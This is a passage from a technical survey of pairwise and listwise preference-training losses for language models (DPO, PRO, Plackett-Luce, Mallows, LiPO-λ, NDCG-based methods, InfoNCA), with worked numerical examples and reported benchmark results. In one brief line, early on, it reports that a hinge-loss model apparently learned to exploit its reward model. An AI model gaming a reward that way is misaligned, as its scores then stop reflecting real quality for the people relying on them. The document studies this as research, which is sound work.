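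A fixed margin seems to work as well as BRIO's growing ones. In tests on four summarisation datasets, SLiC's loss on randomly chosen pairs improved the average ROUGE score by 4.3%, and BRIO's loss improved it by 3.5%. SLiC also kept about 85% of its gain without a term keeping the model near its starting point, whereas BRIO needed its fine-tuning loss. The methods differ in both how they score candidates and the margin they use, and either could explain the difference in results.

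### The logistic loss on every pair

DPO's loss for two answers extends to a pool in the same way. The all-pairs logistic loss takes the negative log of the Bradley-Terry probability for every pair and adds the results:

$$L = \sum_{r_i > r_j} \log\left(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\right)$$

On the running example, the three losses compare as follows:

| Pair, better answer first | Lead of the better answer | RRHF | Hinge, margin 1 | Logistic |
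| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B | −0.3 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.85 |
| A, C | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| A, D | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.44 |
| B, C | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.44 |
| B, D | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.34 |
| C, D | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| Total | | 0.3 | 3.6 | 3.18 |

Almost three-quarters of the logistic loss comes from the five pairs that the model already orders correctly. The force on each pair equals the Bradley-Terry probability of the wrong order, which is 0.57 for A and B and 0.29 for B and D. The forces on each answer add up to 1.35 upwards for A, 0.07 upwards for B, 0.35 downwards for C and 1.07 downwards for D. RRHF would lower B's score, but the logistic loss raises it slightly because the upward forces from B's pairs with C and D outweigh the downward force from its pair with A. A's score rises much faster than B's, so the order of A and B still improves.

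As with DPO's two answers, the force on a pair shrinks as the lead grows but never reaches zero. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026), on image-generating models, describes another weakness of pairwise losses. One unlucky comparison can push down an answer that is good for its pool. Using every pair reduces this risk, as B's case shows.

The choice between hinge and logistic loss matters less than the choice of score the loss is applied to. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, describe DPO as logistic regression on preferences and SLiC as nearly a support vector machine, an older type of classifier that uses the hinge loss. They trained models directly on human comparisons of Reddit summaries and measured how often an AI judge preferred a model's summary to the human-written one. The rate was 61% for the hinge loss on plain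 log probabilities, 67% for the hinge loss on DPO's log ratio, and 68% for DPO. The model trained with the hinge loss on plain log probabilities nevertheless got the best reward model results of the three, a sign that it had learned to exploit the reward model.

In the LiPO experiments, Liu and colleagues applied the logistic and hinge losses to every pair among eight candidates, using the log ratio as the score. The two losses tied at 67% on summaries. On dialogue, the logistic loss won 45% of comparisons and the hinge loss won 42%.

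Meng and colleagues tested RRHF's version of the hinge, which has no margin, on pairs of answers in four settings. On AlpacaEval 2, it trailed SimPO by 7 to 13 percentage points after correction for length. The two methods score answers in the same way, and SimPO's margin explains only part of the gap. On Mistral 7B, RRHF scored 11.6%, about 5 points below a version of SimPO with no margin. The rest could come from SimPO's logistic loss, which keeps widening small leads, or from RRHF's extra fine-tuning term. The size of the gap also depends on the judge. *ConfPO* (2025) graded the same RRHF models with a different setup, and in one setting the gap shrank from 7 points to 1.

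Whichever loss they use, these methods treat each pair in a pool as separate evidence. The logistic loss of 3.18 corresponds to a probability of about 0.04, the product of six Bradley-Terry probabilities. That would be the chance of seeing this order if someone judged each pair independently. Six independent judgments can come out in 64 ways, but only 24 form a ranking. The other 40 contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* argues that splitting a ranking into pairs therefore discards information and uses the data less efficiently than modeling the whole order.

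## Fitting the whole ranking at once

Preference Ranking Optimization (PRO), by Song and colleagues, uses the whole ranking instead of splitting it into pairs. It computes the probability of the complete order from the model's scores and trains the model to increase that probability.

### One answer against the rest

Song and colleagues start from the Bradley-Terry loss that developers use for reward models, and put the language model's own scores in place of the reward model's. They then add every other answer in the pool to the denominator, so that the best answer competes with all of them at once. With the answers numbered from best to worst, the loss is

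$$L_1 = -\log \frac{e^{s_1}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s_i}}$$

This loss ignores the order of the other answers. To use that order too, PRO removes the top answer, sets the second against those that remain, and repeats until only one is left:

$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \log \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{i=k}^{K} e^{s_i}}$$

A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, and this product is the Plackett-Luce probability of the ranking. Minimising the loss therefore maximises the ranking's likelihood under Plackett-Luce, as with the loss Xia and colleagues used for search. *Follow the Winners* (2026) notes that, unlike the search method, PRO fits no separate scoring function and treats the language model itself as the ranker.

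In the running example, the model scores of A, B, C and D are 0.2, 0.5, −0.1 and −0.4, and the stages work out as follows:

| Stage | Best answer left | Competitors | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | B, C, D | 0.275 |
| 2 | B | C, D | 0.511 |
| 3 | C | D | 0.574 |
| Whole ranking | | | 0.081 |

The loss is −log 0.081, or 2.52, and about half of it comes from the first stage, where the model wrongly favours B. A model that gave all four answers the same score would give the ranking a probability of 1/24, or 0.042, and have a loss of 3.18. (The all-pairs logistic loss of this pool also happened to be 3.18, but equal scores would give 4.16 on that scale.)

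The Plackett-Luce loss pushes A up with a force of 0.73 and B up with 0.12, and pushes C down with 0.06 and D down with 0.78. The all-pairs logistic loss pushed each answer in the same direction, but here the force between two answers also depends on the other answers' scores. The first stage splits its downward force among A's competitors in proportion to their exponentiated scores, so B receives 0.37, C 0.20 and D 0.15. If C's score rose, B's share would shrink. In the pairwise loss, the force between A and B is 0.57 whatever the scores of C and D.

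### The Plackett-Luce form of DPO

DPO extends to rankings in the same way, with its log ratio as the score:

$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \log \frac{\exp\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_k \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_k \mid x)}\right)}{\sum_{i=k}^{K} \exp\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_i \mid x)}\right)}$$

*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* calls this loss PL-DPO, and for two answers it is ordinary DPO. In *C-3DPO*, Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025) describe it as a chain of classification problems. With four answers, for example, the model has to pick the right one out of four, then out of the remaining three, then out of the last two.

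PRO uses the average log probability per token instead, and these averages lie close together. In the running example they range from −0.68 to −0.38, which gives the ranking a probability of 0.041, slightly lower than equal scores would give. Putting the same four numbers in the right order would raise the probability to only 0.057. The loss therefore still produces large gradients on pools that the model already ranks correctly.

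The Plackett-Luce loss depends only on the differences between scores, whichever score it uses, so it does not fix their overall level. To fix the level, *LexLattice* (2026), a summarisation system that ranks a document's paragraphs with this loss, adds a second loss computed on each paragraph separately. The problem is more serious when the score comes from the probability of writing an answer, because all the probabilities in the pool can then fall together, as they can in pairwise DPO. For pairs, Asadi and colleagues add a penalty that grows when the two log ratios move in the same direction, and report better answers than DPO's from models of up to 13 billion parameters. They also found that raising the preferred answer's probability does not always give the best model.

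### PRO's temperatures and fine-tuning loss

PRO's fine-tuning loss on the best answer sets the overall level of the answers' scores. With K answers, the loss has a weight of 0.05(K − 1)², which is 0.05 for two answers, 0.2 for three and 0.8 for five.

PRO also makes the ranking loss sensitive to how much worse each answer is. The plain loss treats everything below A as equally wrong, although B's preference score is only 0.3 below A's while D's is 0.8 below. Song and colleagues divide each model score by a temperature, the reciprocal of the gap in preference score r:

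$$T_k^i = \frac{1}{r_k - r_i} \;\; (i > k), \qquad T_k^k = \min_{i>k} T_k^i$$

$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \log \frac{\exp(s_k / T_k^k)}{\sum_{i=k}^{K} \exp(s_i / T_k^i)}$$

Dividing by the temperature is the same as multiplying by the gap. In the first stage of the example, B's temperature is 3.33, C's is 2.5, and A and D both have 1.25. With per-token averages as scores, the temperatures reduce the downward force on B from 0.25 to 0.08 and on D from 0.27 to 0.19.

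When the answers' scores are scaled by different amounts, the formula is no longer a Plackett-Luce probability, and adding the same constant to every score changes the loss. In the example's first stage, the upward force on A is 0.61 and the downward forces total only 0.37, so the loss raises the scores as a group. This happens only with three or more answers, because two answers always share one temperature.

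### How well PRO works

Song and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B on the Helpful and Harmless dataset, first on the original pairs of replies and then with a third answer from Alpaca or ChatGPT. One reward model ordered the larger pools and a different one graded the results, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Method | Original pairs | With an Alpaca answer | With a ChatGPT answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
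| Fine-tuning on the best answer | 48.83 | 57.66 | 63.83 |
| RLHF | 48.93 | 57.28 | 58.65 |
| DPO | 52.75 | 59.27 | 64.10 |
| RRHF | 52.25 | 55.39 | 63.12 |
| PRO | 55.35 | 58.72 | 67.97 |

With two answers, PRO is itself a pairwise method, so its lead of 2.6 points over DPO on the original pairs must come from its score, its temperatures or its fine-tuning loss. PRO led by 63.0 to 54.4 on the harmlessness data, but DPO led by 50.1 to 48.5 on the main helpfulness subset. Song and colleagues suggest that harmlessness is easier to learn because it is largely a matter of tone and politeness.

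The three-answer pools do test ranking, with mixed results. DPO did slightly better than PRO with the Alpaca answer, but PRO did clearly better with the ChatGPT answer, where it almost matched ChatGPT's own score of 68.48. Longer rankings generally raised PRO's reward further. Song and colleagues attribute RRHF's weaker results to its use of pairs, which they say miss the differences across a whole ranking. But most of the benefit came from knowing which answer was best. When they kept only PRO's first stage, which compares the best answer with the rest, its reward fell by just 0.6 points with the Alpaca answer and 0.2 with the ChatGPT answer.

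Human judges saw little difference between PRO's replies and the ones people had preferred in the dataset. The PRO model trained on the original pairs won 22.5% of these comparisons, lost 21.25% and tied the rest. GPT-4 judged it more favourably, with 55% wins and 41% losses.

The fine-tuning loss and the temperatures turned out to matter more than the lower ranks. The next table gives the reward followed by BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences a reply shares with a reference reply:

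| Version | Original pairs | With an Alpaca answer | With a ChatGPT answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full PRO | 55.4 / 21.5 | 58.7 / 22.1 | 68.0 / 23.1 |
| No temperatures | 55.0 / 21.4 | 58.4 / 21.3 | 68.4 / 23.0 |
| No fine-tuning loss | 53.3 / 9.9 | 59.7 / 18.3 | 67.8 / 21.8 |
| Neither | 46.2 / 5.1 | 32.3 / 2.1 | 43.2 / 6.3 |

With both removed, the quality of the text dropped sharply. With the Alpaca answer, the reward fell below untrained LLaMA's 38.9. Removing only the fine-tuning loss in that setting raised the reward but lowered BLEU, so measuring the reward alone would have missed the damage.

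Song and colleagues think that the fine-tuning loss and the temperatures both keep training from penalizing good answers that rank below the best. They may also help because the overall level of the scores is otherwise free. Without the fine-tuning loss, only the temperatures can keep that level up, and only in pools of three or more answers. Removing the temperatures as well lowered BLEU by about 16 points in both three-answer settings and by 5 points with pairs, although the pairs model's BLEU was already lower.

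### Ranking only the top answers

If the lower ranks add little, a developer can stop collecting them. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, borrow models of consumer choice from economics and marketing, in which a person picks the best item on offer or ranks their few favourites. For Plackett-Luce, using only the top k ranks means keeping only the first k stages of the loss. In the running example, the loss is 1.29 for the best answer alone, 1.96 for the top two and 2.52 for the full order.

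They sampled five answers per prompt from Llama 3 8B Instruct, ranked them with a reward model, and trained the same model in several ways, all with DPO's log ratio as the score. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical prompts:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Corrected for length | Arena-Hard | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO, best against worst | 40.2% | 41.2% | 32.6% | 1.5 |
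| DPO, every pair implied by the top two | 38.5% | 33.0% | 29.6% | 11.5 |
| Plackett-Luce, best answer only | 48.1% | 41.3% | 35.6% | 3.5 |
| Plackett-Luce, top two | 47.7% | 40.1% | 35.8% | 3.5 |
| Mallows, top two | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.2% | 3.5 |

The second and fourth rows use the same preferences and the same score, and Plackett-Luce does much better than training on pairs. The comparison is not fully controlled, because the top two of five answers imply seven pairs, and training on all of them meant many more updates on the same answers. InstructGPT's reward model overfitted in a similar situation. Adding the second-best answer did not improve Plackett-Luce's results, much as in PRO's ablation.

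### Using positions instead of score gaps

The last row of the table uses the Mallows model, which dates from 1957. It assumes a central ranking μ₀, and makes other rankings less likely the further they are from it:

$$P(\mu) = \frac{\phi^{\,d(\mu_0, \mu)}}{\sum_{\mu'} \phi^{\,d(\mu_0, \mu')}}$$

Here d is a distance between two rankings, and φ, between 0 and 1, is the dispersion. When φ is close to 0, nearly everyone gives the central ranking, and when it is close to 1, all rankings are about equally likely.

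*MallowsPO* (2024) applied the Mallows model to preference training on pairs of answers, with a separate dispersion for each prompt. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) illustrates the idea with "1 + 1 = ?", on which people agree, and a general open question, on which they don't. Training gives more weight to prompts on which people agree. The method estimates disagreement from how widely the language model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, which may not match how much people disagree.

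For larger pools, the sum over all rankings usually makes the Mallows model impractical. Tang and Feng use a distance called the reverse major index, which gives a short formula. If d answers in the pool rank above a given answer, the chance that someone picks it as the best is

$$\frac{\phi^{d}}{1 + \phi + \dots + \phi^{K-1}}$$

With φ = 0.5 and four answers, the chances are 0.53, 0.27, 0.13 and 0.07, however far the first answer is ahead of the second. The exact loss counts misplaced answers, so it jumps when two answers swap and gives gradient-based training nothing to follow. Tang and Feng replace each jump with the smooth function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which brings back some dependence on score gaps. For the top k answers the loss is

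$$L = -\log \phi(x) \left[\sum_{i=1}^{k-1} (K-i)\, \sigma(s_{i+1} - s_i) + \sum_{j=k+1}^{K} \sigma(s_j - s_k)\right]$$

For the top two in the running example, the bracket is 3σ(0.3) + σ(−0.6) + σ(−0.9) = 2.37. The wrong order of A and B accounts for 73% of that total, because the formula multiplies a mistake at the top by three.

The Mallows loss also differs from DPO in how it treats confident mistakes. Its force on a pair is σ(1 − σ), which is greatest when the two scores are equal. If the model scores the worse answer 5 points higher, DPO's force is 0.99, close to its maximum, while the Mallows force is 0.007. This small force protects the model from wrong labels, but training then hardly corrects the model's own serious mistakes.

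On Llama, the Mallows loss did better with the top two answers than with the best answer alone. Ranking the top three or four lowered its AlpacaEval 2 results slightly, and Tang and Feng suspect that the lower places are harder to order reliably. After correction for length, its large lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 almost disappeared, and SimPO scored higher than both, at 44.2%. Its lead on Arena-Hard disappeared when GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, with DPO scoring 25.9%, the Mallows loss 25.8% and SimPO 27.2%. In length-corrected results, the Mallows loss did better than DPO on Mistral 7B (29.6% against 23.3%) but worse on Gemma 2 9B (55.6% against 58.0%).

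### Separating high-ranked from low-ranked answers

*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, from October 2026, does without a probability for the ranking. It treats the answers as samples from two distributions, one of preferred answers and one of less preferred answers, and trains the model to tell them apart. The separation is measured by an f-divergence, a family of measures that includes the KL divergence. The two versions that worked best use the total variation distance and the reverse KL divergence:

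$$L_{TV} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i=1}^{K-1} \rho_i \left[-\sigma(s_i) + \sum_{j>i} q_{j \mid i}\, \sigma(s_j)\right]$$

$$L_{RKL} = \sum_{i=1}^{K-1} \rho_i \left[e^{-s_i} + \sum_{j>i} q_{j \mid i}\, s_j\right]$$

The scores are DPO's log ratios. The weight ρ_i is proportional to K − i, so higher-ranked answers get more weight, and q_{j|i} is proportional to j − i, so comparisons between answers further apart in the ranking get more weight. For four answers ranked A, B, C and D from best to worst, the weights are 0.50, 0.33, 0.17 and 0 as preferred answers, and 0, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.64 as less preferred ones.

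The force on each answer's score depends only on that score and the answer's rank, not on the other answers' scores. The total variation loss pushes A up about twice as hard as B, whether or not the model already has them in the right order. Unlike Plackett-Luce, which constrains only the differences between scores, both losses also fix their overall level. If the ranking never varied, the reverse KL loss would stop pushing B at a score of 1.39 and C at −0.51. But the downward force on D, the worst answer, stays at 0.64 however low its score falls.

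The paper proves that, at the optimum, the log ratios follow the true order of quality. The probabilities follow it only if β is small enough for the log ratios to outweigh any opposing differences in the reference model's log probabilities. In the running example, the reference model's log probability is 15 higher for C than for B, while B's optimal score is 1.90 higher than C's, so β must be at most 1.90/15, or about 0.13.

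To test the losses, the team collected answers from five model set-ups of different strengths and kept only the prompts on which a reward model separated every neighbouring pair clearly. They trained models that had not yet learned to follow instructions, and compared each model's ranking of held-out answers, by average log probability per token, with the reward model's. A rank correlation of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none:

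| Method | Correlation, Qwen 1.5B | Correlation, Qwen 7B | Best answer ranked first, Qwen 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | −0.04 | 0.439 | 29.3% |
| PL-DPO | 0.05 | 0.453 | 30.5% |
| Mallows | 0.04 | 0.467 | 29.8% |
| Total variation | 0.13 | 0.486 | 28.4% |
| Reverse KL | 0.15 | 0.483 | 29.8% |

The new losses recovered the overall order best, but the total variation version put the best answer first less often than the untrained model did. Pairwise DPO, trained for the same number of steps, reached correlations of 0.04 and 0.448, only slightly below PL-DPO. The choice of divergence also mattered, since the four others the team tried on Qwen 0.5B all did worse than PL-DPO.

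The differences in written answers were larger. An AI judge preferred the total variation model's answers to those of its starting model in 55% to 95% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 49% to 69% for PL-DPO. These figures have no correction for length, and the starting models often failed to answer. When asked for the smallest breed of dog, the 1.5B model trained with PL-DPO repeated the question and then a single token until it ran out of space, while the models trained with the two new losses named the Chihuahua. PL-DPO has no fine-tuning loss to keep the probability of good answers from falling, so this may be the same failure that occurred in PRO without its safeguards.

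## Weighting by the size of the score gaps

Suppose one pool of three answers has preference scores of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01, and another has 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. The first pool contains an excellent answer and a useless one. The answers in the second are about equally good, and a slightly different judge might have reversed their order. A loss that uses only the order treats the two pools alike. In *LiPO*, Liu and colleagues use this example to criticize nearly all earlier methods, and argue that ignoring the gaps between scores makes training inefficient.

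They include PRO in this criticism, but it only partly applies, because PRO's temperatures scale each model score by a gap in preference score. In the second pool the gaps are only 0.01 and 0.02, so PRO's ranking loss hardly changes the model. However, the temperatures don't depend on where the model currently ranks each answer. LiPO-λ, the loss that Liu and colleagues recommend, uses both the gaps and the model's ranking.

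### Discounted cumulative gain

LiPO-λ builds on discounted cumulative gain (DCG), a standard measure of search results. Each document has a gain, which depends on its quality, and a discount, which grows further down the list because documents near the top matter more. For a pool of answers sorted by model score,

$$\text{DCG} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{G_i}{\log(1 + \tau_i)}, \qquad G_i = 2^{r_i} - 1$$

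where r_i is the preference score of answer i, between 0 and 1, and τ_i is its place in the model's ranking. With natural logarithms, the running example gives:

| Answer | Preference score | Gain | Place in the model's ranking | Gain divided by discount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | 0.866 | 2 | 0.788 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.516 | 1 | 0.744 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.414 | 3 | 0.299 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.072 | 4 | 0.045 |

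The DCG is 1.876. The correct order would give 2.062, so putting B above A costs 0.187.

LiPO-λ starts from the logistic loss on every pair, with DPO's log ratio as the score, and multiplies each pair's term by the amount DCG would change if the two answers swapped places:

$$L = \sum_{r_i > r_j} \Delta_{ij} \log\left(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\right), \qquad \Delta_{ij} = |G_i - G_j| \left| \frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)} - \frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)} \right|$$

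The force on a pair is its weight times the Bradley-Terry probability of the wrong order:

| Pair | Weight | Probability of the wrong order | Force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B | 0.187 | 0.57 | 0.107 |
| A, C | 0.085 | 0.43 | 0.036 |
| A, D | 0.229 | 0.35 | 0.081 |
| B, C | 0.073 | 0.35 | 0.026 |
| B, D | 0.365 | 0.29 | 0.105 |
| C, D | 0.034 | 0.43 | 0.015 |

The pair B and D has almost twice the weight of the pair A and B, because D is much worse than B and they are at opposite ends of the model's ranking. But the model already orders B and D correctly by a wide margin, so the forces for the two pairs are nearly equal. The pair C and D, at the bottom of the ranking, accounts for 4% of the total force, compared with 18% under the unweighted logistic loss.

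The loss is listwise even though the formula is a sum over pairs, because a pair's weight depends on where both answers rank in the whole pool. Once training moves A above B, the weight on A and D rises from 0.23 to 0.65, and the weight on B and D falls from 0.36 to 0.13. In the two pools of three answers, if the model has the order right, the weight on the best and worst answers is 0.71 in the first pool and 0.014 in the second, about 50 times smaller.

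### Scores from pairwise comparisons

The gain formula needs preference scores on a fixed scale, and a reward model's raw scores have no natural zero or unit. Liu and colleagues get round this by asking a separate ranking model, with 11 billion parameters, to compare every pair of answers in the pool. The results form a matrix of the probabilities that each answer beats each other one, and an answer's preference score is the average of its row:

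$$r_k = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} P(y_k \succ y_i)$$

In a pool of four, an answer that beats the others with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 scores 0.725, the average of those probabilities and 0.5 for the comparison with itself. The score is relative to the pool, so a good answer scores lower when the other answers are also good. If the ranking model cannot tell the answers apart, they all score about 0.5 and the LiPO-λ weights are close to zero. The disadvantage is that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the pool size.

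The same formula works when people have only ranked the answers, with each probability set to 1 or 0. Three ranked answers then always score 0.83, 0.50 and 0.17. These scores don't reflect how close the answers were, so any benefit from LiPO-λ must come from the answers' positions in the ranking. Liu and colleagues tried this on OpenAssistant, a set of conversations with human rankings. LiPO-λ won 27.1% of comparisons with the top-ranked human answers, compared with 25.5% for all-pairs DPO and 23.5% for Plackett-Luce. There were 155 test prompts, so LiPO-λ's lead over DPO amounts to two or three answers.

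### Seven losses on the same pools

In the main experiment, a model with 770 million parameters wrote eight answers to each prompt, and Liu and colleagues trained copies of it with seven losses. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and replying helpfully in Anthropic's dialogues. The table shows how often the ranking model and a separate AI judge preferred the trained model's answer to the reference answer in the dataset, in per cent, with 95% confidence intervals:

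| Loss | Summaries, ranking model | Summaries, AI judge | Dialogue, ranking model | Dialogue, AI judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squared error, each answer alone | 49.4 ± 1.2 | 39.9 ± 1.2 | 57.6 ± 1.2 | 22.0 ± 0.9 |
| Sigmoid, each answer alone | 64.1 ± 1.2 | 49.3 ± 1.3 | 71.4 ± 1.1 | 25.7 ± 0.9 |
| Softmax | 75.4 ± 1.0 | 58.6 ± 1.2 | 73.2 ± 1.1 | 28.9 ± 1.0 |
| Hinge, all pairs | 87.2 ± 0.8 | 67.2 ± 1.2 | 89.7 ± 0.7 | 42.1 ± 1.0 |
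| Logistic, all pairs (DPO) | 88.5 ± 0.7 | 67.1 ± 1.2 | 91.1 ± 0.7 | 44.8 ± 1.0 |
| Plackett-Luce | 88.3 ± 0.8 | 67.1 ± 1.1 | 90.6 ± 0.7 | 43.3 ± 1.0 |
| LiPO-λ | 90.6 ± 0.7 | 68.3 ± 1.1 | 92.6 ± 0.6 | 47.9 ± 1.0 |

Plackett-Luce does no better than DPO trained on every pair of answers. Liu and colleagues also label the Plackett-Luce row PRO, but the loss they tested lacks PRO's temperatures and fine-tuning term, so the result is weak evidence about PRO.

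LiPO-λ has the highest rate in every column. The ranking model's figures are weaker evidence than the AI judge's, because the ranking model was also used to score the training pools and select the checkpoint. According to the AI judge, LiPO-λ leads DPO by 3.1 points on dialogue, which is more than the uncertainty shown by the intervals. Its 1.2-point lead on summaries could be due to chance, because the intervals overlap.

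The two losses that treat each answer alone did badly. Liu and colleagues conclude that the score values are not enough without comparisons between answers. The squared-error loss has a more specific problem because it trains each model score to equal the answer's preference score, which is never negative. With their β of 0.05, an answer as poor as D, which scores 0.1, would need a log ratio of 2, making it about seven times as probable as under the reference model. The sigmoid version makes answers that score below 0.5 less probable, and it did better on both tasks.

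People also judged the answers. They saw one from LiPO-λ, one from DPO and one from Plackett-Luce, picked the best and rated each from 1 to 5. Three people judged each set:

| Task and model size | LiPO-λ | DPO, all pairs | Plackett-Luce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries, 770 million | 40% (3.80) | 19% (3.63) | 16% (3.67) |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 27% (3.72) | 20% (3.66) | 20% (3.66) |
| Summaries, 11 billion | 27% (3.90) | 25% (3.86) | 19% (3.81) |

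The percentages show how often each answer was judged best, with the average rating in brackets; the remaining cases had no clear preference. On summaries from the small model, LiPO-λ's lead is much larger than the AI judge's 1.2 points would suggest. The lead nearly disappears with the 11-billion-parameter model, and the AI judge's intervals for LiPO-λ and DPO overlap on both tasks at that size.

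Liu and colleagues also removed the gain and the discount from the weight in turn. The complete DCG weight worked best on both datasets.

### Smoothing the ranking measure itself

LiPO-λ uses DCG only to weight a pairwise loss. Other methods train on DCG directly, usually in its normalised form, NDCG, which is the DCG divided by the DCG of the correct order. In the running example, NDCG is 1.876/2.062, or 0.91.

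Zhao, Wang and Yin (2025), in *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments*, give a reason for preferring NDCG to a sum over pairs. With two answers, a logistic loss below log 2 (about 0.69) means that the order is right. With several pairs, an average loss below log 2 doesn't guarantee that every pair is in the right order. In the running example, the all-pairs logistic loss of 3.18 averages 0.53 per pair, although A and B are in the wrong order. By contrast, NDCG reaches 1 only when the whole order is right, apart from ties.

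Like other measures of a sorted list, NDCG changes only in jumps, so training needs a smooth substitute. One of these, ApproxNDCG, comes from search and replaces each answer's place with an estimate:

$$\hat{\tau}_j = 1 + \sum_{i \neq j} \sigma\left(\alpha (s_i - s_j)\right)$$

Each answer that scores well above answer j adds almost 1 to j's estimated place, and each one that scores well below it adds almost 0. In the running example, A's estimated place is 2.35 at α = 1 and 2.00 at α = 25. The estimate at α = 25 is more accurate, but it hardly responds to training, because a small rise in B's score changes it only about one-eighteenth as much as at α = 1.

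Permutative Preference Alignment, or PPA, smooths the sorting instead. For each place in the ranking, it uses the answers' scores to compute each one's probability of being there. In the running example, with a temperature of 1, the probabilities for first place are 47% for B, 35% for A, 14% for C and 3% for D. The gain at that place is the average of the four gains weighted by these probabilities, which is 0.61, while B's own gain is 0.52. This averaging can count an answer more than once across the places, so a rescaling step makes each answer's probabilities across the places add up to 1. Zhao, Wang and Yin (2024) found in *Ordinal Preference Optimization*, an earlier version of the PPA paper, that removing this step lowered a small Qwen model's win rate against its starting point from 64% to 57%, as judged by one reward model.

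They also found that bringing the smooth version closer to true NDCG tended to make the trained model worse. They suggest this is because a closer approximation has more flat stretches where the gradient is zero, and because it forces a strict order on good answers with nearly equal scores. Using the preference score r itself as the gain, instead of 2^r − 1, gave similar results. The two differ by no more than 0.09 when r is between 0 and 1.

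Zhao, Wang and Yin tested the losses on pools of eight answers, with preference scores from a reward model. The table averages four win rates against the starting model, two from reward models and two from benchmarks with GPT-4 as the judge. The Qwen results appear in both versions of the paper, and the Mistral results come from the earlier one:

| Loss | Qwen2 0.5B | Mistral 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
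| DPO, best against worst | 57.1 | 67.4 |
| DPO, best against each of the others | 58.1 | 79.2 |
| DPO, all pairs | 58.7 | 78.3 |
| Hinge, all pairs | 59.7 | 79.3 |
| Plackett-Luce | 58.2 | 79.4 |
| LiPO-λ | 58.8 | 80.7 |
| ApproxNDCG | 59.3 | 77.5 |
| PPA | 60.2 | 80.9 |

PPA has the highest average for both models, but on Mistral it leads LiPO-λ by only 0.1 points and comes first on just one of the four measures. LiPO-λ beats all-pairs DPO clearly on Mistral but only barely on Qwen. The plain hinge loss, which ignores score gaps, beats LiPO-λ on Qwen. On Mistral, by far the largest gain comes from using more than two answers from each pool.

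In *Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking*, Zhou, Wang and Yu (2024) smooth NDCG with a sorting network, a fixed series of comparisons between neighbours that swaps two answers if they are out of order. Their version swaps answers only partially. For example, if A scores 0.2 and B scores 0.5, comparing them at a steepness of 1 makes the upper place 79% B and 21% A. Multiplying the partial swaps together gives a soft sorting of the whole pool in which no answer counts more than once, so the method needs no rescaling step.

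The full method, Direct Ranking Preference Optimization (DRPO), also changes the model score. The new score adds a bonus to the average log probability per token for each place an answer is below the top of the preference ranking. The bonus acts as a margin that grows with distance in rank, as in BRIO. A running average of past scores at each rank adjusts the margin during training.

On Anthropic's dialogues, with pools of eight and GPT-4 as the judge, DRPO beat the dataset's preferred reply 42.8% of the time with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 35.6% for LiPO-λ. With a 1.8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 69.1% and 63.0%. Much of this lead comes from DRPO's new score. When Zhou and colleagues trained the smaller model with DPO's log ratio instead, DRPO fell to 38.3%, and its remaining lead over LiPO-λ was within the stated errors of about 3 to 4 points. The new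 score also raised PiRank, another smooth ranking loss, from 26.1% to 42.4%, almost level with DRPO. The shape of the discount made no clear difference, as four versions, from a gentle square root to a steep square, all scored between 40% and 43%.

On Mistral 7B, DRPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.5%, against 25.3% for LiPO-λ.

### Using the scores as targets

NDCG still depends on sorting. A simpler way to use the gaps is to turn the preference scores into a set of probabilities and train the model scores to match it. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, call their version InfoNCA:

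$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}}$$

Suppose one answer in the pool came from the optimal policy in DPO's derivation, which reweights the reference model by e^(r/α), and the rest came from the reference model. Then the target p_i is the probability that answer i came from the optimal policy. Reinforcement learning methods use similar reward-weighted targets.

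The temperature α decides how much a gap counts. The force on each answer is its target minus its current share of the exponentiated model scores:

| | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current share | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Target, α = 1 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Target, α = 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

At α = 1 the targets are so even that the loss pushes D, the worst answer, up slightly. At α = 0.1 the loss pushes A up and the other three down. As α approaches zero, all the weight moves to the best answer and InfoNCA becomes the first stage of the Plackett-Luce loss, which is the same as DPO when there are two answers.

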